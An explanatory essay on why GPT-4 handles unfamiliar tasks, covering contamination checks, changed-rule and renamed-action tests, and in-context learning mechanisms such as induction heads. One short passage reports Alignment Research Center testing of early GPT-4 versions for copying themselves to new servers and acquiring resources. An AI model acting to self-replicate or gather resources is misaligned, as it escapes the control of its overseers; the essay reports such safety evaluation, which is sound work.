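# Why GPT-4 generalises to tasks it was not trained for, and how much reinforcement learning adds

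## What is claimed about GPT-4, and what would test it

GPT-4 is a large language model, a program that produces text piece by piece, which OpenAI released in March 2023. It did well on exams written for people, scoring around the top 10% of test takers on a simulated bar exam, the test for admission to legal practice. Its predecessor, GPT-3.5, had scored around the bottom 10%. OpenAI (2023) wrote in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* that these exam abilities appear to "stem primarily from the pre-training process", in which the model first learned to predict text. It also reported that the next stage of training, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), did not significantly affect them.

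That statement has led to a wider claim that GPT-4 can handle many kinds of tasks it wasn't trained for, so reinforcement learning on similar tasks would improve it little, or a small amount would be enough to get whatever improvement is possible. The original statement covers only exams, one model and one kind of reinforcement learning. Parts of the wider claim could be true while others are false.

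### How OpenAI trained GPT-4

OpenAI has disclosed two stages of GPT-4's training, the first of which is pretraining. The model receives text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next, a token being a word or a fragment of one. After "The capital of France is", a good model puts most of its probability on "Paris". The penalty for each token is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The penalty is about 0.69 when p is 0.5 and about 0.11 when p is 0.9. Training adjusts the model's weights, the internal numbers that determine its output, to reduce the average penalty, called the loss.

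OpenAI accurately forecast GPT-4's final loss by fitting the curve L(C) = aC^b + c to the losses of smaller models, each trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computation. Here C is the amount of computation and c is the loss that would remain however much computation was used. But loss is an average over all sorts of text, and OpenAI added that certain capabilities remain hard to predict.

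Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text without any particular habit of answering questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives an example from Llama 3.1 405B Base, an open model from Meta. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it gave George W. Bush and then continued with the governor of Florida, a deadline in gambling law, plant breeders' rights and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which has had further training, named Bush, gave his dates in office and stopped. Both models gave the right name, and the further training changed the text around it. OpenAI's statement about exams suggests roughly the same for GPT-4, although a single easy fact cannot show that this holds for hard problems.

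After pretraining, developers usually do supervised fine-tuning. They collect prompts paired with good answers, such as a request for three uses of vinegar and a list of three, and train the model to reproduce the answers token by token. Lambert says this teaches the model the question-and-answer format and lays the base for following instructions.

RLHF works on whole answers. Suppose a user is panicking about a presentation tomorrow, and the model produces two replies, one brusque and one sympathetic. A person marks the better one. Developers use many such choices to train a second model, the reward model, to give any answer a score that approximates human preference. The language model then generates new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kinds more likely. No step checks whether an answer is correct, so correctness affects training only as far as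 the human raters notice it and care about it.

OpenAI modified this recipe for GPT-4. It used GPT-4 itself to grade replies against a written rubric, judging for instance whether a reply was a refusal in the desired style or an evasive one. It then rewarded refusals of harmful requests and helpful answers to harmless ones. It also added supervised examples in areas it wanted to improve. Comparing the base model with what the *GPT-4 Technical Report* calls "the RLHF model" therefore measures the combined effect of all these methods.

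Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with an automatic check. For the problem 17 × 24, the check compares the final answer with 408 and gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. For programming, the check can be a set of tests that the code must pass. Lambert calls RLVR the newest type of post-training, which is everything done to a model after pretraining. OpenAI did not mention an RLVR stage for GPT-4. Laboratories later used RLVR to build reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer.

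OpenAI withheld details of GPT-4's size, hardware, computation, dataset construction and training method, citing competition and safety. It did disclose a few facts about the pretraining data. For example, the data combined publicly available material, such as internet text, with material licensed from other companies, and the vast majority of it cuts off in September 2021.

Researchers often let a model try a problem several times, and pass@k is the share of problems that it solves at least once in k attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^k. At p = 0.05, that is 5% for one attempt and about 92% for fifty. The choice of k can therefore reverse a ranking. A model that always solves half the problems in a test and never solves the other half scores 50% at any k. A second model with a 5% chance on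 every problem would score far lower than the first at pass@1 and far higher at pass@50. OpenAI's own test of GPT-4 on Codeforces, a site for programming contests, allowed ten attempts per problem, so success there is closer to pass@10 than to pass@1.

### Four claims

The wider claim about GPT-4 contains at least these:

1. GPT-4 does tasks that OpenAI did not train it for (the transfer claim).
2. RLHF added little to what GPT-4 was able to do (the RLHF claim).
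3. Reinforcement learning on problems similar to the tested ones would add little (the similar-problems claim).
4. A small amount of reinforcement learning is enough to get whatever gain there is (the dosage claim).

Each claim needs its own experiment. The transfer claim can be tested by scoring GPT-4 on tasks that are demonstrably absent from its training data. The RLHF claim can be tested by giving the same questions to the base model and the finished one. OpenAI did this with the multiple-choice parts of its exams, and the base model averaged 73.7% while the finished model averaged 74.0%.

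To test the similar-problems claim, a researcher would split a collection of problems in two, run reinforcement learning on one part and measure the change on the other. A control model trained for just as long with uninformative rewards would help, because some of any gain may come from learning the answer format. To test the dosage claim, the researcher would track the score throughout the same experiment and see how much of the final gain had arrived after a tenth or a hundredth of the training. If a model gained thirty points in its first hundred steps and then stopped improving, that would support the dosage claim and refute the similar-problems claim.

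Running such an experiment on GPT-4 requires access to its weights, which OpenAI never released, so the evidence on similar problems and on dosage comes mostly from other models. New tests of GPT-4 are also unlikely. OpenAI scheduled its removal from ChatGPT for 30 April 2025 (Tom's Guide, *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4 from ChatGPT*), and on 23 October 2026 it shut down the version that developers could still reach through its programming interface (Batista, 2026, *Fim de uma era*). By November 2026 OpenAI had scheduled even GPT-5 for shutdown and recommended a GPT-6.1 model as the replacement.

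### Evidence that gets moved from one claim to another

Even if reinforcement learning did nothing for GPT-4's exam scores (the RLHF claim), it doesn't follow that reinforcement learning on exam-like problems would do nothing either (the similar-problems claim). RLHF rewarded answers that people preferred and refusals in the right places. OpenAI also trained GPT-4 to make up fewer facts, but its published description mentions no reward for solving, say, chemistry problems correctly, and it withheld the details of the training. If there was no such reward, the flat average shows only that training aimed at other things left exam scores about where they were, which is almost no evidence about what rewarding correct chemistry answers would do.

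OpenAI expected practice on similar problems to improve GPT-4's mathematical reasoning. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* says that OpenAI mixed part of the training sets of MATH and GSM-8K, two standard collections of mathematics problems, into the pretraining data for this purpose. GPT-4 learned from these problems through next-token prediction, not reinforcement learning, so this does not refute the similar-problems claim.

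The safety testing offers a similar hint. The Alignment Research Center, a research group that OpenAI invited to test early versions of GPT-4, found them ineffective at copying themselves to new servers and acquiring resources. OpenAI cautioned that these versions had not been fine-tuned for the task, and that doing so could change their performance.

The RLHF claim also doesn't establish the transfer claim. If the base model does as well as the finished one, the ability came from pretraining, but the task may still have been covered in the pretraining data. A corpus drawn from the internet very probably contains practice papers, worked solutions and study guides for most of the exams in question. A model that learned to answer bar questions from thousands of examples has not gone beyond its training in any interesting sense.

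People also argue that practice is superfluous because GPT-4 already transfers to similar problems without it, but a model that scores well without practice might still score higher with it. Many of GPT-4's scores were also poor. It solved 3 of 45 hard problems from Leetcode, a site of programming exercises, and its Codeforces rating was below the 5th percentile. These scores left plenty of room for improvement, but they don't show that reinforcement learning would have raised them.

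### What counts as "not trained for"

OpenAI stated that it did no specific training for the exams. That rules out deliberate exam preparation, but the pretraining data could still have contained almost anything, so tasks GPT-4 was "not trained for" may differ widely in how new they were to the model.

| Grade | What the training data contained | Example |
|---|---|---|
| New item | Not this exact question, but possibly a near copy | A question about the price of 12 eggs, where the data had the same question about 12 apples |
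| New problem of a familiar type | Many problems of the type, but no near copy of this one | A two-step shopping problem with its own quantities and its own twist |
| New type | No problems of the type | Arithmetic in a notation that someone invented for the test |

A high score on new items may reflect little more than memory with small substitutions. A high score on new problems of a familiar type shows that the model has learned a method it can reuse. That is a significant ability, but only success on new types of problem supports the strong form of the transfer claim. These distinctions also matter for reinforcement learning, because once a model has practised on similar problems, that type is familiar to it, and its later scores on that type cannot count as transfer to an unfamiliar one.

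OpenAI checked for contamination, the presence of test questions in the training data, by searching for each question individually. It removed spaces and symbols from the questions and the pretraining data, picked three random 50-character strings from each question, and searched the data for any of them. OpenAI acknowledged that this method can miss reworded questions. It was also not meant to detect other problems of the same type. The check did not cover the RLHF data, which OpenAI thought too small to be likely to contain any particular question.

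GSM-8K, a set of grade-school word problems, is a good example of the middle grade because OpenAI disclosed that it had included part of the benchmark's training set in GPT-4's pretraining data. GPT-4 scored 92.0% on the test questions, about 1% of which also appeared in that data. Because of the training-set overlap, OpenAI advised readers to place the result somewhere between true transfer from a few examples in the prompt and full tuning for the benchmark.

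Whether a task is of a new type depends on how broadly the type is defined. A bar question about a disputed contract belongs to the type "bar question", but also to "apply a rule to a set of facts" and "read a passage and answer". The broader the definition, the fewer tasks count as new. A researcher therefore has to say how broad a type is before claiming that GPT-4's training data contained no examples of it.

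Outsiders also cannot inspect GPT-4's full training data. If they find one example of a type of task on the public web, that type was likely in the data. To show that a type was absent, someone would have to search all of the data, including licensed material that outsiders cannot list, by kind of problem and not by matching strings. Even a developer with full access can include test tasks by accident. OpenAI discovered only during its own checks that parts of BIG-bench, a large collection of test tasks, had got into GPT-4's training set, and it left BIG-bench out of its results.

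Outsiders have to work around this. They can invent a task, alter a familiar one so that the memorised answer becomes wrong, or use material written after September 2021. Each method makes it less likely that GPT-4 has seen the task before, but none rules it out, and dates are weaker evidence than they seem. OpenAI used prompts from 2022 for the free-response sections of the AP exams, which American pupils take for college credit, but its string search flagged all three English Literature questions as present in the pretraining data. The questions may quote older passages, or they may be among the small amount of later text that OpenAI says the data contain, but outsiders can't tell which without access to the data.

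## How well GPT-4 did on unfamiliar tasks, and how much was memory

The main evidence for the claim that GPT-4 generalises to tasks it was not trained for is the unusually wide range of tests it did well on. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* gives its scores on more than thirty exams and contests, which it took without exam-specific training. GPT-4 reached about the 88th percentile on the LSAT, the US law school admission test, and about the 99th on the verbal part of the GRE, which graduate schools use. On the 2020 semifinal of the US biology olympiad, its score matched the top 1% of contestants. It got the highest possible mark on nine of fifteen AP exams and answered 77% of the theory questions for the Advanced Sommelier certificate correctly.

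To help GPT-4 with the format, OpenAI began multiple-choice prompts with solved questions from a similar exam, each with an explanation. GPT-4 then wrote its own explanation before choosing a letter. For most exams, OpenAI adjusted this procedure on a practice paper and then tested GPT-4 once on the real paper.

How hard people find a test was a poor guide to how well GPT-4 would do on it. GPT-4 outscored nearly everyone in a biology olympiad, but it got only 2 out of 5 on both AP English exams. On the AMC 10, a mathematics contest for pupils up to the tenth grade, it solved 5 of 25 problems, which is the average result of guessing among five options.

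OpenAI also ran GPT-4 on benchmarks, which are standard test sets for comparing models. On all of them except HumanEval, OpenAI used few-shot prompting, which puts a few solved examples in the prompt without changing the model's weights. The last column below gives the best earlier result by any system, including systems tuned for the benchmark.

| Benchmark | Task | GPT-4 | Best earlier system |
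|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects | 86.4% | 75.2% |
| HellaSwag | Common sense about everyday events | 95.3% | 85.6% |
| AI2 Reasoning Challenge | Grade-school science questions | 96.3% | 86.5% |
| WinoGrande | Working out what a pronoun refers to | 87.5% | 85.1% |
| HumanEval | Writing Python functions | 67.0% | 65.8% |
| GSM-8K | Grade-school word problems | 92.0% | 87.3% |
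| DROP | Reading comprehension with arithmetic (F1 score) | 80.9 | 88.4 |

GPT-4 lost only on DROP, to a network designed for numerical reasoning over text. Some of its wins are weaker evidence than others. PaLM, a Google model also given five examples, held the earlier record on WinoGrande, so GPT-4 didn't beat a tuned system there. On GSM-8K, GPT-4 had trained on part of the training set. The HellaSwag win is stronger evidence because OpenAI computed that score on a secret set of questions, which makes it hard to explain by memory of the questions.

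OpenAI also machine-translated the MMLU questions. In 24 of 26 languages, including Latvian, Welsh and Swahili, GPT-4 scored higher than the best earlier model had scored in English. A machine-translated Welsh version of an astronomy question is very unlikely to have been on the web before OpenAI produced it, so GPT-4 probably didn't rely on having seen the exact wording. It may still have learned the underlying fact from English text. The result shows a real but limited kind of transfer, in which GPT-4 could use what it knew in a form it hadn't met.

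### The demonstrations from Microsoft

In *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, Bubeck, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2023) at Microsoft, OpenAI's main partner, tested GPT-4 mostly on tasks they had made up instead of standard benchmarks, hoping to avoid anything it could have memorised. They asked for a proof that there are infinitely many primes in which every line rhymes, and for a stable way to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail. They also asked for a unicorn in TikZ, a language for drawing figures with code. GPT-4 produced a crude but recognisable one, although the version they tested worked only with text.

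Success on tasks like these is hard to explain by memorisation alone, because proofs about primes and rhyming verse are both common, but a text that is both is rare. Outsiders could not check the results properly, because the researchers used an early version of GPT-4 that OpenAI never released, and anyone who ran the same prompts on the public model was testing a different one. The researchers also had no full account of the training data, so they could not show that a task was absent from it. Most of the evidence consists of single conversations, which show that GPT-4 could do such things at least once, but not how reliably. The researchers acknowledged that their approach was informal.

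### What OpenAI's search of the training data could find

OpenAI tried to measure the contribution of memory with the string search described earlier, which flagged a question if any of three random 50-character strings from it appeared in the pretraining data. OpenAI then removed the flagged questions, recomputed the exam score and reported the lower of the two.

This search catches altered copies of long questions more reliably than altered copies of short ones. Suppose the training data contain a copy of a 600-character question with one digit changed in the middle. A 50-character string can start at 551 places, and 50 of these put the digit inside the string, so each string has about a 9% chance of missing the copy. The chance that all three miss it is less than 0.1%. But in a 60-character question, every possible string includes the digit, so the search always misses the copy. It also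 misses a copy of any length if someone has changed a word or number every few dozen characters. This is a serious gap for short arithmetic problems, because new versions often differ only in their names and quantities.

The search can also flag questions that GPT-4 had never seen. OpenAI searched for the question or its accompanying text, without the answer and sometimes without the answer options. If an exam quotes a published book, the quoted passage can produce a match even if the exam question and its solution appear nowhere in the data.

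Surprisingly, GPT-4 did better on the LSAT questions that the search had not flagged. The search flagged 39 of the 100 multiple-choice questions, and excluding them raised the score from 163 to 169. The percentages in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* imply that GPT-4 answered 51 of the 61 unflagged questions correctly, but only 25 of the 39 flagged ones. It also did better on unflagged questions in the quantitative part of the GRE, with 88% correct compared with 71% on flagged ones. On the multiple-choice part of AP English Literature, it did worse on unflagged questions, with 60% correct compared with 76%, although only ten questions were unflagged. The search flagged no questions on the bar exam.

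The differences were mostly small and went in both directions, so OpenAI concluded that contamination had little effect on the overall results. That's reasonable for verbatim copies, but the flagged and unflagged questions may have differed in difficulty. If the flagged LSAT questions were harder, GPT-4 could have gained from having seen them and still scored lower on them. To isolate the effect of having seen a question, OpenAI would have needed to compare seen and unseen questions of equal difficulty.

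Small effects can also matter when the margin is small. The search flagged a quarter of the HumanEval problems, and GPT-4 scored 65.6% on the rest, below the earlier record of 65.8%. The claim that GPT-4 beat the best earlier system therefore depends on the flagged problems.

### Problems from after the cutoff

Outsiders can't repeat OpenAI's search, but they can test GPT-4 on problems that appeared after its cutoff in September 2021. In *ChatGPT Participates in a Computer Science Exam*, Bordt and von Luxburg (2023) used an algorithms exam that about 200 of their students at Tübingen took in February 2023. It included multiple-choice questions, small proofs, pseudo-code and graphs to draw. GPT-4 got 24 of 40 points, and the students averaged 23.9. GPT-4's answers were marked under the same scheme as the students' but not blind, whereas GPT-3.5's answers were marked blind and got 20.5 points.

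An average mark on a newly written exam is evidence that GPT-4 did more than recall particular questions. It is much weaker evidence that GPT-4 can solve new types of problem, and Bordt and von Luxburg warned against reading it that way. Universities all over the world teach the same algorithms, and the web is full of solved exercises that resemble those in the exam. GPT-4's marks were also more uneven than a student's usually are, with full or nearly full marks on several of the ten exercises and zero on two. GPT-3.5 wrote a very good answer to a dynamic programming exercise that students tended to struggle with, but failed some of the exercises students found easiest, which only required working through a standard algorithm step by step.

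GPT-4 did far worse on problems from Codeforces, the programming contest site, where its rating of 392 put it below the 5th percentile. OpenAI tested it on ten recent contests of about six problems each, simulating each contest a hundred times and adjusting the rating repeatedly until it settled. The model solved nothing in roughly half of the simulations, which gave a rating of zero, so 392 is an average of many zeros and some much higher ratings. Its best rating on a single contest was around 1300.

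Part of the gap between GPT-4's Codeforces rating of 392 and its 90th-percentile score on the bar exam comes from the tests themselves. People who enter programming contests for fun are better at programming than AP pupils are at psychology, and a program gets credit only if it passes every test. The gap therefore doesn't prove that GPT-4 could only recite. But we would also expect a gap if GPT-4 depended on familiar problems, because contest organisers try to set problems that contestants haven't seen. GPT-4 also did worse on Leetcode as the problems got harder, solving 31 of 41 easy ones, 21 of 80 medium ones and almost none of the hard ones. Later OpenAI models trained with reinforcement learning on code reached far higher Codeforces ratings, so GPT-4's weakness at contest programming was not a limit on language models in general.

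Old and new problems from the same site make a fairer comparison. In March 2023 the programmer Horace He reported that GPT-4 had solved ten out of ten of the easiest Codeforces problems from before 2021 and none of ten recent ones. In *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time*, Roberts, Thakur and colleagues (2023) extended this comparison to 6,738 Codeforces problems from before GPT-4's training cutoff and 1,378 from after it. They had GPT-4 write a program for each problem and recorded the share of test cases it passed. They also used several hundred puzzles from Project Euler, a site of mathematical problems that people usually solve by writing code.

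Newer problems might be harder, so Roberts and colleagues didn't rely only on the drop in success. They reasoned that if GPT-4 was drawing on memory, it should do better on problems that appeared more often in its training data. They approximated this frequency by counting how often each problem's name or number appeared on GitHub, where programmers publish their code. They then estimated, separately for old and new problems, how success depended on this count, holding the official difficulty rating constant.

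For old Codeforces problems, each one-unit increase in the logarithm of the count was associated with 4.5% higher odds of passing a test case. Odds are p/(1 − p), so a 30% chance would become about 31%. For old Project Euler problems, the odds were 47.8% higher, which would turn 30% into about 39%. New Codeforces problems showed no measurable association (odds ratio 1.000, 95% interval 0.986 to 1.014). GPT-4 solved none of the seventy-odd new Project Euler problems.

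It is hard to explain why the association disappeared for new problems unless memory played some role. If popular problems were easier in a way that the difficulty rating missed, GPT-4 should have done better on the popular new ones too. But Roberts and colleagues acknowledged that some unmeasured factor could be responsible, and recent problems have had less time to spread across GitHub. One of their checks also did not support the memory explanation. When they gave GPT-4 a problem's number and asked for its title, it was no better at naming problems with more mentions on GitHub.

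On Codeforces GPT-4 had to write a program, but on Project Euler it had to give the final number without running any code, even though most of the puzzles there need a computer. GPT-4 therefore probably remembered the Project Euler answers it got right, and its complete failure on new puzzles is weak evidence about whether it could have programmed a solution. The Codeforces results are a better guide to its skill. On new problems there, GPT-4 was still more likely than GPT-3.5 to pass test cases, and it did better on easy problems than on hard ones, as one would expect if its ability were limited but real.

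The same drop appears in GPT-4o, which OpenAI released a year after GPT-4. *Perish or Flourish?* (2026) sorts programming tasks by release date and reports GPT-4o's pass rates in four languages. In Java, the model passed 52.0% of the tasks released before its training cutoff but only 32.8% of the later ones. In Scala, its pass rate fell from 35.8% to 21.6%. Its rates in Haskell and OCaml, which appear much less in training data, were low throughout and hardly changed. If the later tasks were simply harder, those rates would probably have fallen somewhat too, although they had little room to fall.

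### Familiar tasks with changed rules

A recently written problem can still be of a familiar type. To test GPT-4 on less familiar problems, researchers took tasks it did well and changed a rule, so that the usual answer became wrong but the method stayed the same. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) includes eleven such tasks, one of which is two-digit addition in base 9. In ordinary arithmetic, 45 + 38 is 83. In base 9 one carries at nine instead of ten, so 5 + 8 gives 4 with 1 to carry, and the answer is 84. A model that has learned the procedure for addition only has to change when it carries, but one that has mostly memorised ordinary sums can't use them here.

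The other tasks had the same design. GPT-4 had to predict the output of programs in "ThonPy", an invented version of Python that numbers list items from 1 instead of 0. It also had to judge whether chess openings were legal with the knights and bishops swapped, find chords on a guitar with altered strings, and draw logical conclusions from premises that contradict common sense, such as that all corgis are reptiles.

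GPT-4 might fail such a task only because it misunderstood the new rule, so Wu and colleagues added an easy control question to each task. In base 9 they asked which number comes after a given number, and in chess they asked where the knights and bishops start. GPT-4 usually passed these controls, so in most cases its errors came when it had to apply the rule.

GPT-4 did worse on task after task when the rules were changed, often by a wide margin, whether or not the prompt told it to think step by step. In most cases it still did better than chance. Wu and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 had some general ability at these tasks but also relied on procedures that worked only under the usual conditions.

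The results suggest that GPT-4 relied partly on memory and partly on more general skill. It added better in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in bases 9 and 11, although 9 and 11 are closer to ten. Of the altered guitar tunings, it did best with drop D, which guitarists commonly use. In both cases it did better on the variants people write about more often, which suggests learned habit. But the kinds of problem GPT-4 did better on under normal rules were also the ones it did better on under changed rules. Pure recall would not produce that pattern, because memorised answers to the normal version are wrong in the altered one.

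When Wu and colleagues put up to sixteen worked additions in the prompt, the gap in accuracy between base 10 and the other bases narrowed. It remained large in bases 9, 11 and 16, and the gains had levelled off by the sixteenth example.

They also repeated the unicorn test with a public version of GPT-4 and another drawing language, asking for various objects upright, rotated and upside down. GPT-4 drew the upright versions well enough. When asked to turn an object, it sometimes drew it the usual way up, and sometimes turned it but drew it much worse, as with the unicorn and a cake. It placed a control line correctly in each printed example, so it had evidently understood the instruction.

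This experiment may have made GPT-4 look less flexible than it was, because some of the altered tasks are harder in themselves. A musician who has to name the fifth note of a tune in an unusual key may first recall it in the usual key and then convert it, which adds a step. People under time pressure would probably do worse on many of the altered tasks too. But these tasks were uncommon rather than unknown, and GPT-4 might have done even worse on rules that were truly absent from its training data. Base-9 addition appears in textbooks, and Wu and colleagues noted that the web quite likely contains rotated drawings of some of their objects.

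### Unlikely answers and renamed actions

Another test for habit keeps the rule fixed and varies how likely the correct answer is as text. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) predicted that a model trained on next-token prediction would be worse at producing rare text, even when the task has a definite answer and the text's probability shouldn't matter. They tested this with a cipher that shifts every letter thirteen places, so that "cat" becomes "png". GPT-4 decoded 51% of the messages when the hidden text was a likely sentence and 13% when it was an unlikely sequence of words.

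Decoding works letter by letter, so the two kinds of message require the same steps. The difference suggests that GPT-4 was partly guessing a plausible sentence from the letters it had decoded. Such guessing helps with ordinary messages, so a score on them overstates how well GPT-4 could carry out the procedure.

In *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*, Valmeekam, Marquez and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-4 on Blocksworld, an old artificial intelligence problem in which a hand rearranges stacks of coloured blocks, one at a time, into a given pattern. GPT-4 received the rules and wrote a plan for each problem, and a program checked whether the plan worked. About a third of the plans did. The researchers then gave the actions unrelated names, such as "attack" for picking a block up off the table and "feast" for taking one off another block, without changing the logic. Fewer than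 5% of GPT-4's plans worked after the renaming.

A conventional planning program performs the same with either set of names. A person would find the new names confusing too, since "feast" has its own associations, but could write down which word stands for which action and solve the original problem. GPT-4 rarely managed anything equivalent, even though its prompt contained the complete rules. This is the clearest failure among these tests, because the new names removed only the problem's resemblance to familiar text.

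GPT-4 and other models of its generation failed in this way, but in 2024 the same group found that o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model, solved nearly all of the ordinary Blocksworld problems and about half of the renamed ones.

### How new a task GPT-4 could handle

GPT-4 had little trouble with new questions on subjects that its training data covered well. It would be very hard to get its results on the secret HellaSwag questions and the translated MMLU questions by remembering test papers. Memorisation did raise some scores, most clearly on Project Euler and to a smaller extent on older Codeforces problems, but it cannot explain the general level of the exam results.

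GPT-4's results on new problems of a familiar type varied between subjects and even within one. It matched the average student on a new algorithms exam but did very badly on recent programming contests, which also test algorithms. Exam questions can usually be solved with a standard method taught in the course, whereas contest problems require working out which methods apply and how to combine them, which GPT-4 often couldn't do. Its result on the AMC 10, a school mathematics contest, also fits this explanation.

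No test here used a type of problem that was certainly missing from the training data, so the strong form of the transfer claim hasn't been strictly tested. The changed-rule tasks come closest. GPT-4 usually did better than chance on them but much worse than on the normal versions, and it almost always failed with the renamed blocks. The claim that GPT-4 could do tasks it wasn't trained for is accurate for new questions in well-covered subjects and for unusual combinations of familiar material, but it becomes steadily less accurate as tasks move away from what people commonly write about.

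These failures are also relevant to the similar-problems claim. GPT-4 could state the rule of base-9 counting and still get base-9 sums wrong, so the skill seems more unreliable than missing. People often make an unreliable skill reliable by practising with feedback. Whether reinforcement learning does the same for a language model needs to be tested separately, but GPT-4's scores on these tasks were low enough to leave plenty of room for improvement.

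## How a language model works out a new task from its prompt

People can get a language model to do a new task by describing it in the prompt or giving a few solved examples, which researchers call in-context learning. The model's weights don't change, so what it learns from the prompt doesn't carry over to the next conversation. GPT-4 had to rely on in-context learning to do base-9 sums and to plan with renamed blocks. Studies of smaller models help explain why GPT-4 could do some unfamiliar tasks and not others.

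### Why predicting text requires doing tasks

Pretraining lowers the next-token loss, the average of the penalty −log p over all the tokens. For a text of T tokens, this is

L = −(1/T) Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here t is the position in the text, and the bar means that the model has read all the tokens before it.

A lot of text contains tasks, though the formula has no term for them. Suppose a web page lists countries with their capitals, and the model has processed the text as far as "Egypt:". A model that predicts only that some city comes next might give "Cairo" a probability of 0.001, for a penalty of 6.9. A model that identifies the pattern in the list, and has learned Egypt's capital, might give it 0.9, for a penalty of 0.11. Similarly, predicting the French version that follows an English sentence is a translation task, and predicting the answer that follows a question is a question-answering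 task. Memorising old documents does little to lower the loss on new ones, so a model trained on varied text lowers its loss by learning to do the tasks that the text contains.

Learning any single task lowers the average loss very little. If one token in a million is the answer to a multiplication, cutting its penalty from 6.9 to 0.11 lowers the average loss by about 0.000007. Pretraining therefore most strongly favours skills that help with a lot of text, which is consistent with GPT-4's better results on things people often write about.

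Researchers noticed in-context learning in GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, but it became widely known with GPT-3. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) describes GPT-3, which had 175 billion weights and was given every task purely as text, without any further training. It sometimes came close to systems that developers had tuned for a particular task, but it struggled with other tasks. OpenAI later used the same kind of prompt for most of GPT-4's benchmark scores.

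### Copying from earlier in the text

All of these models are transformers, networks that process text in a series of layers. A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each token, and its attention heads move information from earlier tokens to later ones. Some of them, called induction heads, continue a pattern that has already appeared in the text. Take the sequence A B C A B, in which each letter stands for any token:

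1. A head in an earlier layer adds to each token a record of the token before it. C now carries the record "after B".
2. At the final B, the induction head searches for an earlier token with the record "after B" and finds C.
3. The induction head copies C forward, which makes the model more likely to output C next.

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains that if a text has mentioned Michael Jordan, the same steps make "Jordan" more likely after the next "Michael". The model doesn't need to have stored a link between the two names. The steps would work equally well for an invented name absent from the training data, so this is a small case of generalisation.

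Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, argued that these heads might account for most in-context learning. They measured in-context learning by how much lower a model's loss was on the 500th token of a text than on the 50th. In models with more than one layer, this difference rose from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 early in training, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, and then stayed there. A difference of 0.4 means the model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability late in the text as near the start.

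Induction heads formed during the same period. Single-layer models, which cannot link two heads in succession, did not form induction heads and learned little in context. When the researchers changed the design so that one layer could also use the preceding token, these models began to learn in context too. The researchers also switched off individual heads in trained models and found that induction heads produced nearly all of the in-context learning in small models made only of attention layers.

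The evidence for large models was weaker. Olsson and colleagues had no switch-off experiments for their full-scale models, so they relied mainly on the timing, which can mislead. Models may learn to combine layers in general at that point, which would produce induction heads and other useful mechanisms at once.

Researchers found induction heads in a 13-billion-weight model that could do more than copy. One helped with translation between English, French and German. Another worked on lines such as "June grape: 1" and "blue pear: 3", where the number depended on whether the first word was a month or a colour and whether the second was an animal or a fruit. To predict the next number, this head put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the correct kind, even though their words were usually different. These hand-picked examples show that induction heads can match abstract patterns,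 but not how much such heads contribute to the model's overall ability.

### Heads that carry the task

In *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, Crosbie and Shutova (2024) later switched off induction heads in two larger models, Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B, which have about 8 and 20 billion weights. Removing even a few of these heads lowered performance on abstract patterns by up to about 32%, bringing it close to chance. On language tasks, the models lost most of the benefit of examples in the prompt.

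Other heads, called function-vector heads, seem to matter more for language tasks. They carry a compact representation of the task that the examples illustrate. To find them, researchers average each head's output over many prompts for the same task, such as naming a country's capital. They then shuffle the answers in a new prompt, so that its examples no longer show the task, and insert the head's averaged output. If the correct answer becomes more likely, the head was carrying information about the task. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) reports that in GPT-J, an open model, some but not all of these heads were also induction heads.

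This overlap complicates any switch-off experiment, because removing an induction head may also remove a function-vector head. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) therefore removed each kind while sparing the strongest heads of the other kind. They tested 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion weights, giving ten solved examples in each prompt. In models with more than a billion weights, removing induction heads lowered accuracy about as little as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads lowered it a lot, and the gap grew with model size.

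Induction heads mattered more in all but the smaller models when Yin and Steinhardt used Olsson and colleagues' measure, which is the loss at different points in a text. Much of the disagreement therefore comes from using one name for two abilities. A model can get better at predicting a long text because names and phrases recur, and this has little to do with learning to name capitals from three examples.

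The dispute isn't fully settled, because Yin and Steinhardt didn't test models as large as Crosbie and Shutova's, and abstract patterns may rely more on copying than language tasks do. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) supports the second explanation. Two small Qwen2.5 models predicted artificial token sequences no better than chance after their induction heads were removed, and a 3-billion-weight model did much worse without them.

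Yin and Steinhardt also found that many function-vector heads had behaved like induction heads earlier in training, and suggested that learning to copy helps a model develop the more abstract mechanism. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, tested whether a model needs strong copying to learn tasks from its prompt. They trained a billion-weight model but excluded tokens from the loss if the model could have predicted them by copying what followed an earlier match, which removed about 32% of the tokens. The resulting model's accuracy at repeating random sequences was 66% lower than that of an ordinary model trained on the same text.

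The new model was still about as good as the ordinary one at tasks whose answers it had to produce for itself, averaging 19.5% across 34 such tasks, compared with 20.6%. When Şahin and colleagues excluded prompts that happened to contain the correct answer among the examples, the new model scored 22.1% and the ordinary model 15.1%. The ordinary model had evidently got some of its answers by repeating them from the prompt. Both models were small and scored poorly, and the new one still had some weak induction heads, so the experiment doesn't show that a model can do without them. But it does make it unlikely that the sudden arrival of copying gives a model its ability to learn other tasks from examples.

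### Examples as evidence about the task

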